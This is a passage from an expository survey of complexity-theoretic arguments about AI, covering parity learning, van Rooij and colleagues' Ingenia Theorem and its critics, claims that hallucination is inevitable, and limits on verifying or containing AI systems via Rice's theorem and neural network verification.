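In a batch of b examples, each example contributes about 1/b to the average. If the rounding error ρ is well below 1/b, that contribution survives rounding, and a suitably designed network can recover information about individual examples. Gradient descent can then simulate any polynomial-time learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. Batch averages differ from the true average by about 1/√b. If ρ is well above 1/√b, rounding can hide everything specific to the batch, and gradient descent is no more powerful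 than statistical queries. For b = 1,000, the two thresholds are 0.001 and about 0.03. Gradient descent can do at least as much as statistical queries at any batch size. With exponentially small rounding errors, it can simulate any polynomial-time learner even when it uses all the data at once.

So the statement "gradient descent cannot learn parity" is false without further conditions. But in the simulation, the network's designer chooses the connections and starting weights so that each update writes part of an example into the weights and carries out the next step of a program. Practitioners don't train networks this way, and the theorem gives no reason to think that a standard network with random starting weights would learn Gaussian elimination if its gradients were more precise.

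### Showing the learner the intermediate steps

Parity also becomes learnable if the training data include the steps of the calculation. Suppose the four secret bits of an input are 1, 0, 1 and 1. A teacher who knows the secret can give three labels instead of one:

- the parity of the first two secret bits, 1 + 0 = 1;
- the parity of the other two, 1 + 1 = 0;
- the parity of those two results, 1 + 0 = 1, which is the final answer.

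Each label is now the parity of just two values that the learner can see. The learner can identify the right pair because its parity always matches the label, while any other pair's parity matches half the time. If the four secret bits are hidden among 100, the learner has to check 4,950 pairs for each of the first two labels and 5,151 for the last, or about 15,000 in all. Without the intermediate steps, it would have to check 3.9 million subsets of four. With 32 secret bits, the steps reduce the search from about 10²⁶ subsets to at most 260,000 pairs. For gradient descent, each step is a sparse parity with k = 2, which has a comparatively large gap between relevant and irrelevant weights.

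*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua, 2022) proved that recurrent networks trained by gradient descent can learn parity this way. Its theorem covers any task that splits into polynomially many simple steps, each depending on a fixed number of earlier results. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki, 2024) extended the parity result to a one-layer transformer. If the model is given the correct earlier steps during training, a single gradient update is enough. If it must use its own earlier steps, it can still learn efficiently with extra data used to check them.

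These theorems are consistent with the cryptographic bounds. A pseudorandom function is also a circuit of simple gates, so a learner that saw every gate's output could work out the circuit, including the key. But only someone who already has the key can supply those outputs. Attackers have extracted keys from real devices in a related way, by measuring power consumption that depends on intermediate values.

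### Rewarding only the final answer

Reinforcement learning often rewards a model for its final answer without checking the steps. For parity, this reward gives almost no guidance to a model that starts from nothing. A chain that uses three of the four secret bits and one wrong bit gives the right answer half the time, the same as a random guess. The model would have to find all four bits by chance before its reward improved.

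The situation changes if the model has already seen some complete solutions. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Nikolaos Tsilivis, Eran Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies training data in which most examples give only the parity and a few write out every step. A model that imitates these data usually guesses the answer without writing out the steps. Suppose it writes out the steps 10% of the time and is then always right, while its guesses are right half the time. If each round of training imitates only the outputs with correct answers, the odds that the model writes out the steps double each time, from 1:9 to 16:9 after four rounds. By then it writes them out 64% of the time.

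Tsilivis and colleagues proved for a simplified model that this recipe learns parity efficiently unless the share of long examples is exponentially small in the number of bits. If only one answer in a billion were long, the model would almost never produce a long answer that could be rewarded. They saw similar behaviour when they trained Llama language models on mathematics problems.

Easy training examples can replace written solutions. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data*, Yuval Ran-Milo and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer transformer that must follow a path through a graph and is rewarded only for reaching the right endpoint. They proved that it learns to write out the path step by step if enough training examples need only a few steps, and that learning becomes infeasible if such examples are too rare. Parity also has easy examples.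 When nearly all the input bits are 0, many examples have at most one 1 among the secret bits that determine the label, so the label correlates with each of those bits.

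## The argument that human-level AI cannot be learned from data

A good cipher is easy to compute but no efficient learner can predict it. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that human cognition is out of reach for a similar reason. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Human cognition is a form of computation, so some algorithm produces human behaviour.
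2. Building human-like AI by machine learning means finding such an algorithm, or a rough equivalent, from samples of human behaviour.
3. No polynomial-time method can do this, even with perfect data and a very low standard for success. They call this the Ingenia Theorem.
4. Real data are worse and a real standard would be higher, so the real task is at least as hard.
5. Every AI system that engineers finish comes from a method that stops in a reasonable time, so it fails even the low standard.

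The theorem is correct for the problem it defines. The dispute is about whether that problem has much to do with human behaviour.

### The engineer's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any machine learning method for free, including methods nobody has invented yet. Each data point pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. She can draw as many pairs as she likes from a distribution D, and they contain no errors.

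Her task, AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of at most K bits for an algorithm A such that, with probability at least δ(n),

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset a person might show in situation s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of a random guess. Both δ and ε can be small, but they must be at least 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large.

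Suppose n is 100, behaviours are strings of ten bits, and 8 of the 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation. A random guess is right 0.78% of the time. If ε(n) is 1/n², the engineer's program needs to be right only 0.79% of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues set the standard this low so that a proof that it is hard to meet would also apply to any stricter standard. They also allow A to run quickly, so the difficulty lies entirely in finding it.

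### The proof

The proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a number k and a source of n-bit strings with one-bit labels. The task is to decide which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. In the first, some fast program of at most k bits predicts every label. In the second, no program of at most k bits, however slow, predicts the label correctly with probability greater than 1/2 + 2^(−n^c), where c is a fixed constant between 0 and 1.

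A fast method for AI-by-Learning would solve Perfect-vs-Chance. One would treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, set K to k, run the method many times, and test each resulting program on fresh examples. For n = 100, suppose each run has a 1/100 chance of producing a program that is right 51% of the time. The chance that none of 1,000 runs succeeds is then about 0.004%. With c = 1/2, no program in the "chance" case is right more than 50.1% of the time. Testing on a million fresh examples measures each program's accuracy to within about 0.05 percentage points, so a cut-off at 50.5% separates the two cases.

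*NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) had already proved that telling these cases apart is NP-hard under randomized reductions, which are translations that may use random choices. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give fast randomized methods for every problem in NP. So the Ingenia Theorem requires the hypothesis R ≠ NP, which Pitt and Valiant also needed for the three-profile rules. The refutation of ETH does not affect this hypothesis, because the new satisfiability algorithms still take more than polynomial time.

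### Where the proven hardness lies

In Hirahara's hard cases, whenever a short perfect program exists, it computes a parity function. Gaussian elimination quickly finds a rule that fits the examples, but deciding whether that rule can be compressed into a much shorter program is NP-hard.

So the hardness depends heavily on the size limit, k. A parity rule on n bits takes about n bits to write down, one for each position. If k were larger than that, a solver could find a rule by Gaussian elimination and test it on fresh examples. A rule that passed would be a program within the limit, which would settle the question. Hirahara's hard cases must therefore have a limit below roughly n bits, so the program has to be shorter than the description of a single situation.

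Language models are far outside that range. A model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 128 billion bits, while a text of a million tokens, at 17 bits each, takes up 17 million. In 2022, it was still an open problem whether learning is NP-hard when the learner may output any fast program of any polynomial size. Hirahara describes evidence that one common kind of reduction cannot prove that it is.

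Van Rooij and colleagues could close this gap by assuming that good ciphers exist, since no fast learner can predict a good cipher, however large a program it uses. The theorem would then rest on a stronger assumption than R ≠ NP, but one that most cryptographers accept.

### What the authors conclude

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that scaling up to situations of human complexity would take an astronomical amount of time and data. They write that AI systems, however impressive they look, will be "off by light-years" and wrong in exponentially many situations, and that anything built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". They apply this conclusion to language, reasoning and perception as well as to the whole mind, because each of these alone involves an unlimited range of situations. Building the mind piece by piece would not help either, they argue, because a fast way to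 make the pieces and join them would be a fast way to make the whole.

They also reject the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. They argue that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed must prove that a fast procedure exists and that they have it.

In June 2026, van Rooij and Guest restated the result for psychologists in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, writing that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI" (artificial general intelligence, their term for human-level AI). In Radboud University's press release *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that even with astronomical resources, companies "won't even be able to get close".

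### Guerzhoy's objections

The main published critique is *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024). It appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original paper.

Guerzhoy's central objection is that the meaning of D changes partway through the argument. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal argument, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. The reduction runs a method for learning human behaviour on data from Perfect-vs-Chance, where the method may well fail even if it works on human behaviour.

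The proof works if D is arbitrary, but AI-by-Learning is then the general problem of learning any efficiently computable function from examples, and theorists have known since Valiant's 1984 paper that this is probably intractable. If D is human behaviour, nobody has shown that Perfect-vs-Chance reduces to the resulting learning problem. Guerzhoy compares calling that problem intractable with calling one particular formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete, when the formula might have only two literals in every clause and so be easy to solve.

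The restriction to efficient sampling does not fix the argument, because it still allows far too many distributions. Human chess moves, for instance, mostly obey the rules of chess, while an efficiently sampled distribution need not obey any rules. The restriction does fit the assumption that people's brains are efficient computers, and Guerzhoy notes that van Rooij has treated it as significant.

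Guerzhoy uses ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to illustrate the problem. The proof works just as well if "situation" is replaced with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label". It would then show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done it well since 2012. The same substitution would also wrongly imply that no fast learner can tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

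A third objection concerns inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some rules over others. Convolutional networks, for example, detect the same small patterns everywhere in an image, which suits photographs. No learner is best for every possible function, but for any particular computable function a good learner exists. This makes the proof harder to repair, because a repair would have to rule out every bias that might suit human behaviour. Guerzhoy grants that this isn't an error in the proof itself.

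Van Rooij and colleagues assume that an algorithm for human behaviour exists. If D is fixed as human behaviour, one possible "learner" ignores its data and prints that algorithm. Nobody knows how to write this learner, but complexity theory counts a problem as easy if a fast method exists, even an unknown one. A hardness theorem about people would therefore need a family of distributions, such as one for each set of skills people might acquire, and a proof that hard problems can be translated into members of that family.

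Guerzhoy also rejects the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. The theorem's setup makes the engineer's problem easier by giving her perfect data, but harder by requiring a method that copes with arbitrary distributions. The proof does not show that her problem is easier than the real task overall.

Van Rooij and Guest's 2026 article presents the theorem as established and does not take up these points.

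### The case for the authors

The theorem does rule out one kind of argument for human-level AI. If R ≠ NP, no efficient learning method can copy every process given enough examples, so we can't conclude that a method will copy people just because they are one more process. A forecast of human-level AI has to rely on something more specific, such as evidence about how well particular methods learn from human data. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable. But the original paper's standard is too strict, since engineers had no proof that gradient descent would train large image classifiers either, and experience with smaller ones was still good evidence.

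The best reason for thinking that human behaviour is nearly arbitrary is that people can think of endlessly many new sentences and, with pen and paper, can in principle carry out any algorithm. Some human behaviour really is unpredictable for this reason. For example, a person can choose two large primes, write down their product and then write down the primes. Sampling such texts is easy, but predicting the primes from the product means factoring it. Fortnow, in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, notes that models often learn from distributions that are easy to sample but not easy to compute, and argues that they manage this complexity through probability. A model can assign some probability to every plausible pair of primes without knowing the right one.

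Guerzhoy considers a repair along these lines and finds two problems. First, people have limited working memory, so they write down intermediate steps, and seeing those steps may make the learner's task much easier, as it does for parity. Second, if the steps are left out, the task may become hard but uninteresting. For example, messages encrypted with a secret one-time pad, a list of random bits as long as the message, can't be predicted without the pad, but no one expects a human-like system to predict them because other people can't either.

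This repair has a further problem, because the engineer's program only has to beat chance on average over all situations. A hard subset of situations therefore doesn't make the task hard if the rest are easy. Suppose a program behaves appropriately in 5% of situations and guesses at random in the others, where 0.78% of its guesses are right. Its overall score is 5.7%, more than seven times chance.

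For ordinary text, the standard is trivial to meet. Suppose the situation is a passage of English, the behaviour is the next word, and only the word the person actually wrote counts as correct. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a random guess is right 0.002% of the time. About one word in twenty is "the", so a program that always answers "the" is right about 5% of the time, however long the passage is.

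Nobody would call that program human-like. But the argument depends on the low standard being unattainable, which would make every higher standard unattainable too. For this kind of human behaviour, the low standard is easy to meet, and the theorem doesn't show whether the higher ones can be met.

### From "not polynomial" to "astronomical"

Even if the theorem did apply to people, it would show only that no polynomial bounds the running time at every size of situation, not how many steps any particular size takes. Van Rooij and colleagues say that the computation required becomes astronomical for situations of "medium to large" n, but the theorem doesn't determine the n at which that begins.

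A reduction can also make a lower bound much weaker. Suppose that satisfiability takes 2^s steps for a formula of s bits, and that a reduction turns the formula into a learning problem with situations of s^10 bits. For a text of 17 million bits, s is about 5.3, so the lower bound is only 39 steps. The true number might be vastly higher, but showing that would take a different proof. The theorem therefore cannot supply a calculation to support the comparison with the death of the sun.

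The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and denies that complexity theory has practical implications for the bounds on AI or human capabilities, on the grounds that its results mainly concern how fully general, deterministic methods behave in the limit. This is too strong, because Hirahara's theorem covers randomized methods, and cryptographers choose key lengths by estimating how much computation attacks would need at specific sizes. The Ingenia Theorem, however, does not include an estimate of the computation needed at specific sizes.

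### Failing the general task and being a "decoy"

The argument is weakest where it applies the theorem to existing AI systems. If R ≠ NP, every fast training method fails on *some* efficiently sampled distribution, but that distribution need not be the one for human behaviour.

A satisfiability program can fail on some formulas and still solve others correctly. If R ≠ NP, a program that tries n² random assignments and then gives up must fail on some formulas. But on the three-clause formula from the first section, where five of the eight assignments work, its nine tries find a correct solution more than 99.9% of the time.

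A system can be wrong in exponentially many situations and still be right in most of them. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible situations of 100 bits, so a system that behaved like a person in 99% of them would still be wrong in about 10²⁸.

Van Rooij and Guest also argue, without relying on the theorem, that a system could match human behaviour closely without working as a mind does. People could predict the tides from tables long before they could explain them, and a digital clock and an analogue clock show the same time by different mechanisms. This is a good reason not to treat a language model as a theory of cognition, or to assume that it can stand in for participants in a psychology experiment. But a system that is a poor model of the mind can still be able to do what people do.

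### Evolution and children

In the workshop paper *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) raises an objection from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms with human-level language. If producing such organisms is intractable for any physical process, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened here. Perhaps we would only ever observe a planet where such an event had happened, but Guerzhoy thinks it more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to accept that it did.

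This is a serious problem for the claim that human-*level* AI is out of reach, but less so for the claim about human-*like* AI. Producing something can be much easier than copying it. Anyone can choose a 128-bit cipher key by flipping coins for a few minutes, but an outsider who sees only the cipher's outputs cannot reproduce the key. Similarly, evolution produced the distribution of behaviour that people now call human without having to match a given one.

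Children have to learn their community's language and customs from the behaviour of others, and they do so within a few years, from far fewer words than a language model receives. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that cognition is computation and let Dr. Ingenia use any method, so she could use the one a child's brain uses. If that method is efficient, human behaviour can be learned efficiently and so cannot be one of the hard distributions. The theorem still applies to children as general learners, and they too would fail on Hirahara's examples.

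One objection to this comparison is that children do more than receive samples. They ask questions and try things out, and choosing one's own experiments can make learning far easier, as it does for parity. But AI developers can also let their systems experiment, and a theorem about learning from samples alone would not cover those systems.

The other is that a child starts with a brain shaped by evolution, which supplies the right inductive bias. That is probably true, and if so, Guerzhoy is right that bias matters. But the size of the human genome suggests a limit on how much bias a designer would have to supply. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs at two bits each, or about 775 megabytes, not counting the cell that reads it. Finding an equivalent might still be very hard, since evolution took billions of years and no theorem shows how much faster an engineer could be.

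### What measured abilities can refute

In October 2026, AI systems found algorithms for satisfiability, 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths. For mathematics, results like these count heavily against van Rooij and colleagues' claim that systems built in the short run "won't even be able to get close" to human capacities such as reasoning and problem-solving.

They do not refute the Ingenia Theorem. The theorem concerns how the required computation grows as problem size increases without limit, so no performance at a fixed size, tested on finitely many situations, could refute it. They also do not show that the systems are human-*like*. Solving a problem that had defeated every expert is, if anything, unlike what people do, and a system can be superhuman at mathematics and still misjudge why a chess opponent left the room angry.

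AI systems also do not learn only from samples of human behaviour. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules and games against itself, without any human games. A program can check a model's mathematical proof and reward the model if the proof is correct, even if no person has written that proof. So even a sound proof that copying people is intractable would not rule out every way of reaching human-level ability.

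Van Rooij and Guest accept that AI systems may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks" and deny only that they can do so across all domains. This makes their position consistent with almost any single result, because any task a system masters can be called well-circumscribed afterwards. Van Rooij and colleagues make the position even harder to test by writing that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". A fairer test would fix the range of situations and the standard of comparison in advance, include situations that neither the system nor its developers had seen, and give the same test to people. If a system repeatedly did as well as people on such tests, the "decoy" claim would be hard to defend, though the theorem would still be true.

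## Whether errors are unavoidable and learned systems can be checked

Any test covers only finitely many situations, so a system that passes may still fail in others. Some researchers argue from theorems about computation that every language model must sometimes hallucinate (give a plausible but false answer) and that no method can check a learned system completely.

### Answers built to contradict the model

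In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a language model as a program that always stops with an answer, and the truth as a function f that gives one correct answer to every question. They prove that for every such model there is a computable f for which it answers infinitely many questions incorrectly, however long it trains.

The proof constructs f to suit its argument. Suppose that all answers are whole numbers and version i of the model has trained on the correct answers to the questions before question i.

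| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 0 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Version 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Version 2 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Correct answer | 5 | 8 | 9 |

The correct answer to question i, f(i), is one more than the largest answer that versions 0 to i give. Each version k is therefore wrong on question k and every later question. A program can compute f by running the versions.

But f need not match the facts. If question 1 is "What is 3 + 4?" and version 0 answers 7, the proof makes 8 the correct answer. The proof therefore doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable in the real world, which Xu and colleagues conclude because their formal world is part of it. The proof picks f after the model, whereas the real truth doesn't depend on which model someone builds. For any computable truth fixed in advance, such as the rules of arithmetic, some program answers every question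 correctly, and that program is a language model by their definition.

The conclusion does hold for some real questions, such as those in the halting problem. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) also proves a stronger theorem, that there is a single set of correct answers on which every possible model is wrong infinitely often. These answers must be uncomputable, because a program that computed them would be a model that made no errors.

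A model can avoid these errors by declining to answer. If asked whether a program ever stops, it could run the program for a million steps, answer "yes" if the program stops within those steps, and otherwise answer "I don't know". Xu and colleagues reply that once a model answers any question outside its training data, some f contradicts that answer. This is true, but it again requires choosing f after the model.

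Tools such as databases help by giving a model information about f that doesn't come from training examples. Xu and colleagues concede that their theorem for all computable models doesn't apply in that case. But a model with a code interpreter is still a computer program, so it can't solve the halting problem. Longer reasoning doesn't change this, because it only makes the program run longer.

Suzuki and colleagues also object that infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. Suppose question 0 comes up with probability 1/2, question 1 with probability 1/4, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question from number 20 onward makes infinitely many errors, but the chance of meeting one is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. They prove that with enough correct training data, the probability of an error can be as small as desired, whatever the correct answers are.

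The proof uses a program that memorizes answers to all short questions, which takes an enormous amount of data. With an alphabet of 27 characters, there are about 200 trillion strings of up to ten characters. The theorem therefore shows that the diagonal argument can't explain high error rates, but not that real models can reach low ones.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) also studies error rates, for a learner that sees strings from an unknown language and must produce new ones. Allowing a higher rate of invalid strings strictly enlarges the range of problems a learner can handle. For some collections of languages, however, an adversary can choose the examples so that the learner never produces a valid string.

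### A fixed budget of operations

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) estimate that a transformer performs about N²·d operations on N tokens, where d is the length of each token's vector, regardless of what the tokens mean. From this they conclude that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt contains a task of size n, with n less than N, that takes on the order of n³ steps or more. They apply the same conclusion to agents built on language models.

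In their test, a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a prompt of 17 tokens. This supports the claim that the number of operations doesn't depend on the prompt's meaning, but it doesn't fit the formula N²·d, which gives less than a million for 17 tokens and vectors of 3,072 entries. Almost all the operations come from multiplying by the model's 3.2 billion weights, which takes two operations per weight for each token.

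A single pass can't carry out a computation that needs more operations than the pass performs. To show that such tasks exist, Sikka and Sikka cite the time hierarchy theorem, a 1965 result that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. The theorem doesn't show that any particular task is impossible in a single pass, and some of their examples are possible in one.

One task is to count the strings of length k that can be made from n tokens. Listing them all takes about n^k steps, but the count can be calculated without listing them because it equals n^k. For two tokens and length 20, it is 1,048,576. Sikka and Sikka would still call a correct answer a hallucination if the model had not carried out the task correctly, though most people don't use the word that way.

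Another example is multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications by the school method. But the matrices contain 2n² numbers, so the prompt length N is at least 2n² tokens, and the paper's formula, N²·d, gives the model at least 4n⁴·d operations, which is more than enough.

The argument must also account for longer reasoning, since Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with chains of thought of polynomial length can solve every problem in P. Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, partly because each pass still has the same limited complexity. But a Turing machine changes only one symbol per step, and with enough steps it can carry out any computation. Sikka and Sikka also argue that real models can't write enough tokens for many complex tasks. This is true of tasks that need exponentially many steps, but those are impractical for every other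 computer too.

An agent can also run a program instead of doing the steps itself. Sikka and Sikka accept that composite systems may mitigate the limits and that several models working together can do more than one model alone. Because agents commonly have access to such tools, little of their claim about agents remains.

### Checking an answer without redoing the work

Sikka and Sikka argue that one agent can't reliably check another's work either, because checking is often harder than doing the work. Their example is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. They assume that the checker must compare all of the possible routes, of which there are about 6 × 10¹⁶.

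A checker can use better methods. One from 1962 builds up the shortest routes through larger and larger groups of cities, which takes on the order of n²·2ⁿ steps for n cities. For 20 cities that is about 420 million steps, which an ordinary computer can do in a few seconds. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues proved that a tour of 85,900 locations was the shortest possible, though this took about 136 years of processor time spread over many machines.

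Checking an answer can also take much less computation than finding it. One can check whether C is the product of two matrices A and B by picking a random list r of zeros and ones and comparing A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two differ with probability at least one half, so twenty independent tests miss an error less than once in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the twenty tests take about 60 million multiplications, whereas computing the product by the school method takes a billion. Rūsiņš Freivalds published this check in the 1970s, and it contradicts Sikka and Sikka's claim that checking a task that takes n³ steps itself takes n³ steps in general.

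### Errors on facts without a pattern

Neither argument explains why a model might invent a stranger's birthday, which requires very little computation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical explanation that would hold even for a learner with unlimited computing power.

They compare writing a statement with judging whether a statement is valid. Suppose that half of a set of statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. A language model can classify them by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

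error rate when writing ≥ 2 · (error rate when judging) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and how often they actually occur. If the training data contain nothing about a person's birthday, no classifier can beat guessing, so the error rate when judging is 1/2. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so a well-calibrated model that states a date is almost always wrong.

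Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements about birthdays, and 20 million of them concern a person who appears only once. A method of Alan Turing's uses this 20% share to estimate the chance that the next statement will concern somebody new. A calibrated model must assign about that much probability to statements about new people, but their birthdays can't be inferred from the training data. With these numbers, the exact theorem gives an error rate of at least 18%, with 99% confidence.

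The result depends on calibration, which pretraining encourages. If δ weren't close to zero, scaling some probabilities up or down would reduce the loss. But a finished assistant doesn't have to remain calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers using a fixed database and a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", never hallucinates. They therefore say hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pretraining.

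"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of hallucinations after pretraining largely to grading. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines give no credit for admitting uncertainty. It proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and deducting nine points for a mistake. Answering with 80% confidence then loses one point on average, while answering with 95% confidence gains half a point.

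Search can supply a missing fact, such as a stranger's birthday, but if the search fails, guessing is still the best policy under ordinary grading. Longer reasoning can't supply the missing fact, but it helps when the model has the necessary information and processes it badly. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one.

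Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that AI tools may be hallucinating less, but that their remaining errors are often convincing enough for users to miss. This is consistent with the grading explanation but doesn't show that grading causes the errors.

### Rice's theorem and harmless programs

If a model will sometimes be wrong, its users may want to rule out at least the dangerous errors before they run it. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, limits what a general checking program can do. It applies to properties of a program's behaviour rather than properties of its text, such as length. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

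*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the same reasoning to harm. For any program T and input I, one can write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T halts on I. A perfect test for harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such test exists.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* assumes that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program on any input, and concludes that no algorithm can guarantee its containment. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Cambridge research centre CSER, points out that engineers need to check particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Designers could also build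 an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

A system can be possible to check even if it can run any program. In the proof, running T is harmless, and the danger comes from the next step. The proof doesn't apply to a system that runs programs in isolation, stops each one after a million steps and never connects the result to a harmful action.

A checker could also approve only the programs it can prove harmless and reject the rest. It would reject some harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one. Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that always answers and is always right. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that theorems of this kind "deny 100%-guarantees for security". That is correct for a universal test, but a proof about one program can still guarantee a precisely stated property.

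### Systems that always stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose avoiding the problem by using only systems with a guaranteed stopping time. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always stops. If its input has L bits, a program can run the network on all 2^L inputs and pass each output to a second program, the judge, which decides whether it is acceptable. Whether all the outputs are acceptable is therefore decidable, but the check is impractical. A prompt of 100 tokens at 17 bits each has 1,700 bits, which allows more than 10⁵¹¹ inputs.

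A less demanding method is to check each output as it appears and replace any unacceptable one with a safe default. Every output of the combined system then passes the check. This guarantee is only as good as the check, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the check is the main difficulty.

They also suggest building systems from verified parts, combined only in ways that preserve the desired property. This works for a property such as stopping, since a finite chain of programs that each stop also stops. It is harder for harmlessness, because two programs that each reveal half of a password may be harmless separately but not together. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, notes that an agent that calls a model in a loop can fail to stop, and proposes limiting the number of steps.

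Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that such a guarantee covers only one fixed system. If the system rewrites itself, the new version must be checked again, and no algorithm can decide for every self-modifying system whether it will still be safe after its next change. He concludes that a system can have a lasting certificate only if its behaviour has stopped changing.

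The undecidability result follows from Rice's theorem, but the conclusion about lasting certificates is too strong. Suppose a program rewrites its own strategy every day, but a fixed component that it can't modify limits its output to between 0 and 1. A certificate that the output stays in that range will remain valid however the strategy changes. Gumbau Mezquita treats containment methods of this kind as a sacrifice of generality, speed or exactness, but many engineers would accept that sacrifice.

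### Verifying one network

Even for one fixed network, checking every input can be infeasible. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of networks of ReLU units, which replace negative totals with zero, is NP-hard. The three-clause formula from earlier sections shows how a reduction can work. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. A clause has the value min(1, a + b + c), where a, b and c are the values of its three conditions and NOT x counts as 1 − x. ReLU units can compute this as 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c).

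The network adds up the three clause values and subtracts a penalty of three times each input's distance from 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. At x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, every clause has the value 1 and the penalty is zero, so the output is 3. With all inputs at 1/2, the clauses still add up to 3, but the penalty of 4.5 lowers the output to −1.5. The penalty is large enough that the highest output always occurs at inputs of 0 and 1. The output therefore reaches 3 if the formula is satisfiable and never exceeds 2 if it isn't, so proving that the output never exceeds 2 means proving that no assignment satisfies the formula.

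Verification tools try to avoid most of the exponential search. A ReLU unit is a linear function when its total is positive and zero when its total is negative. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. But if a tool can use simple bounds to determine which case applies to all but 20 units for the inputs in question, only about a million combinations remain.

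Katz and colleagues' program verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights each. By 2025, α,β-CROWN, which won that year's international verification competition, could verify properties of some image classifiers with millions of weights. A typical proof shows that no sufficiently small change to a given picture will alter the label the classifier gives it. Large language models have thousands of times more weights, and nobody knows how to write "harmless" as an inequality about their outputs.

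### Finding the circuit behind a behaviour

Researchers can also try to understand how a network produces a behaviour by looking for a circuit, a small set of units that is enough to produce it. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies two versions of this problem, both NP-hard. The first is to decide whether some circuit of at most u units gives the same output as the whole network on a particular input, and the second is to decide whether one does so on every input.

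One of their proofs starts from the clique problem. In the earlier map, countries 1, 2 and 3 all border one another and 4 borders only 3. The network built from this map has ten units, one for each country and each border, plus an input and an output. A border unit is active only if the circuit contains both of its countries, and the output requires three active borders. A circuit of eight units can use borders 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3, because these involve only three countries. Any other three borders involve all four countries and need nine units. Finding an eight-unit circuit therefore means finding three countries that all border one another.

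The problems are also W[1]-hard with respect to circuit size, so searching only for small circuits probably doesn't make them tractable. A network of 1,000 units has about 3 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20 units to check. Adolfi and colleagues report that even approximate versions of the problems are intractable.

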